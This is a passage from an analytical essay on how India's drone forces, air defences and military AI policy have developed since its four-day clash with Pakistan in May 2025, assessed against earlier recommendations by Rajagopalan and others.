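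Cheap defences seem to have worked fairly well. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited India's integrated air defence network and its old anti-aircraft guns, which were still in service because of modernisation delays and proved cost-effective against small drones. A defender who fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. *India Drone Challenge*, from the New Delhi military think tank USI of India, warns that large defence companies are already struggling to replenish stocks of counter-drone systems. Guns ease that problem, but each one covers only a small area, so India needs many of them and a network to direct their fire.

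Haider went further and concluded that drones had largely failed against air defences. He expects both air forces to rely first on anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. India is developing the Rudram-I and Rudram-II, with ranges of 200 and 300 kilometres, while Pakistan has about 100 Brazilian missiles that reach 60 to 100 kilometres. His evidence that drones failed is the small number of confirmed hits, which gives his conclusion some support but could also reflect how little either side has disclosed. Still, he is probably right that drones have to compete for money with faster and less vulnerable weapons.

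Rajagopalan's concern about Russian supplies is also relevant to the fighting. Carnegie Endowment singled out the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed jointly with Russia, and its use on Su-30 fighters. The Su-30MKI is one of the two Russian-designed jets for which she had reported a strain on spare parts. Her concern did not come true over four days, but a war lasting months would test the supply of parts much more, and drones could not easily replace an aircraft that launches a heavy cruise missile.

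Civil drone rules could do little against drones launched by another state. Basrur's worry about escalation is more relevant. She argued that drones allow precise attacks that a government can deny, which raises the risk of miscalculation. On the night of 8–9 May, for example, India justified its second wave as a reply to an attack that Pakistan said had never happened. A hotline lets one side ask about such an attack, but that side may not believe the answer.

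### What India has changed since

India has spent more on drones and reorganised its army to use them. Soon after the fighting, Smit Shah of Drone Federation India, an industry body, told Reuters that the country could spend as much as $470 million on drones over the next 12 to 24 months, about three times the earlier level (Onmanorama, 2025). This is an industry estimate, not a budget. Spread over one or two years, it equals about 3 to 7 per cent of the air force's annual modernisation budget, which Rajagopalan reported had been reduced to $7.15 billion. Spending at that level would not force India to give up many fighters, though a much larger programme might.

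The Indian government plans to spend more on drones. *Shield and Sword*, in the trade publication Aviation & Defence Universe, describes a mission called Swarm Shakti that aims to make India a global drone hub by 2030, with funding of 160 to 180 billion rupees, or roughly $2 billion. The German broadcaster DW reported on a proposed purchase of Indian-made drones for reconnaissance, supply and attack, including loitering munitions. These plans fit the move towards domestic production that Rajagopalan expected in 2024. She attributed that move to Russian delays and the confrontation with China, but the fighting with Pakistan is at least as important a reason for the recent purchases.

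The army is setting up three kinds of drone unit. Ashni platoons give infantry battalions their own surveillance and attack drones, Divyastra batteries do similar work for the artillery, and Shaktibaan regiments specialise in attacks with autonomous weapons. Aviation & Defence Universe put the planned number of regiments at 15 to 20 and urged the army to raise them faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a wider move towards equipping each corps with many smaller drones. Rajagopalan had made no recommendation on any of these changes.

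Manufacturers have had trouble working out what the army wants. In January 2026 Small Wars Journal reported that unclear requirements and timetables were holding back production, because private firms want predictable orders before they invest in large factories. Rajagopalan had made a similar complaint about civil rules in 2018. On 6 April the army released a technology roadmap for drones and loitering munitions. Republic Bharat's *'Cheap, Lethal, Everywhere'* welcomed it as a sign of foresight and a signal to industry. The roadmap should help firms choose what to develop, but they still need contracts before they can pay for production lines.

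In August 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi pledged a networked air defence system with several layers. That autumn the three services tested drones and counter-drone equipment in an exercise called Cold Start, which DW described as India's largest drone war games to date. None of Rajagopalan's recommendations covers such defences, though the defences address the weakness that the Jammu attack exposed.

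Defences that worked against Pakistan may be less useful against China, which worries Rajagopalan more. CENJOWS reports that China deployed the GJ-11, a stealth combat drone, at Shigatse in Tibet in August and September 2025. China also operates a surveillance drone from there, the WZ-7, which flies far above the reach of old anti-aircraft guns. A second crisis with Pakistan could also look different. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* predicts that each side's perceived failures will drive its purchases, while military technology changes quickly enough to alter the next confrontation. This favours buying drones in small batches and replacing the designs often, which is awkward for manufacturers who want large, stable orders.

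India's armed forces have meanwhile adopted a policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It treats autonomous weapons as a key capability, along with drone swarms, AI-assisted cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis (Pubby, *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, The Economic Times, 17 March 2026). Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force, drew up the policy and promised to retain "meaningful human oversight."

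That promise is hard to interpret, because an autonomous weapon chooses its target without further human action. It could mean that a commander sets limits before launch. For example, a commander might let a loitering munition search a particular valley for radars for 30 minutes, after checking whether the valley contains a civilian airport whose radar the weapon might attack by mistake. It could also mean that a person watches the flight and can call off the attack. This works only while the radio link works, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. Limits set before launch are therefore more dependable, although they cannot account for a school bus that drives into the valley after launch.

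The promise of oversight fits the legal concerns Rajagopalan and her co-authors raised in 2022, but the decision to embrace autonomous weapons does not follow from anything she recommended. India has also made that decision before governments have reached the kind of political agreement she and her co-authors wanted as a first step.
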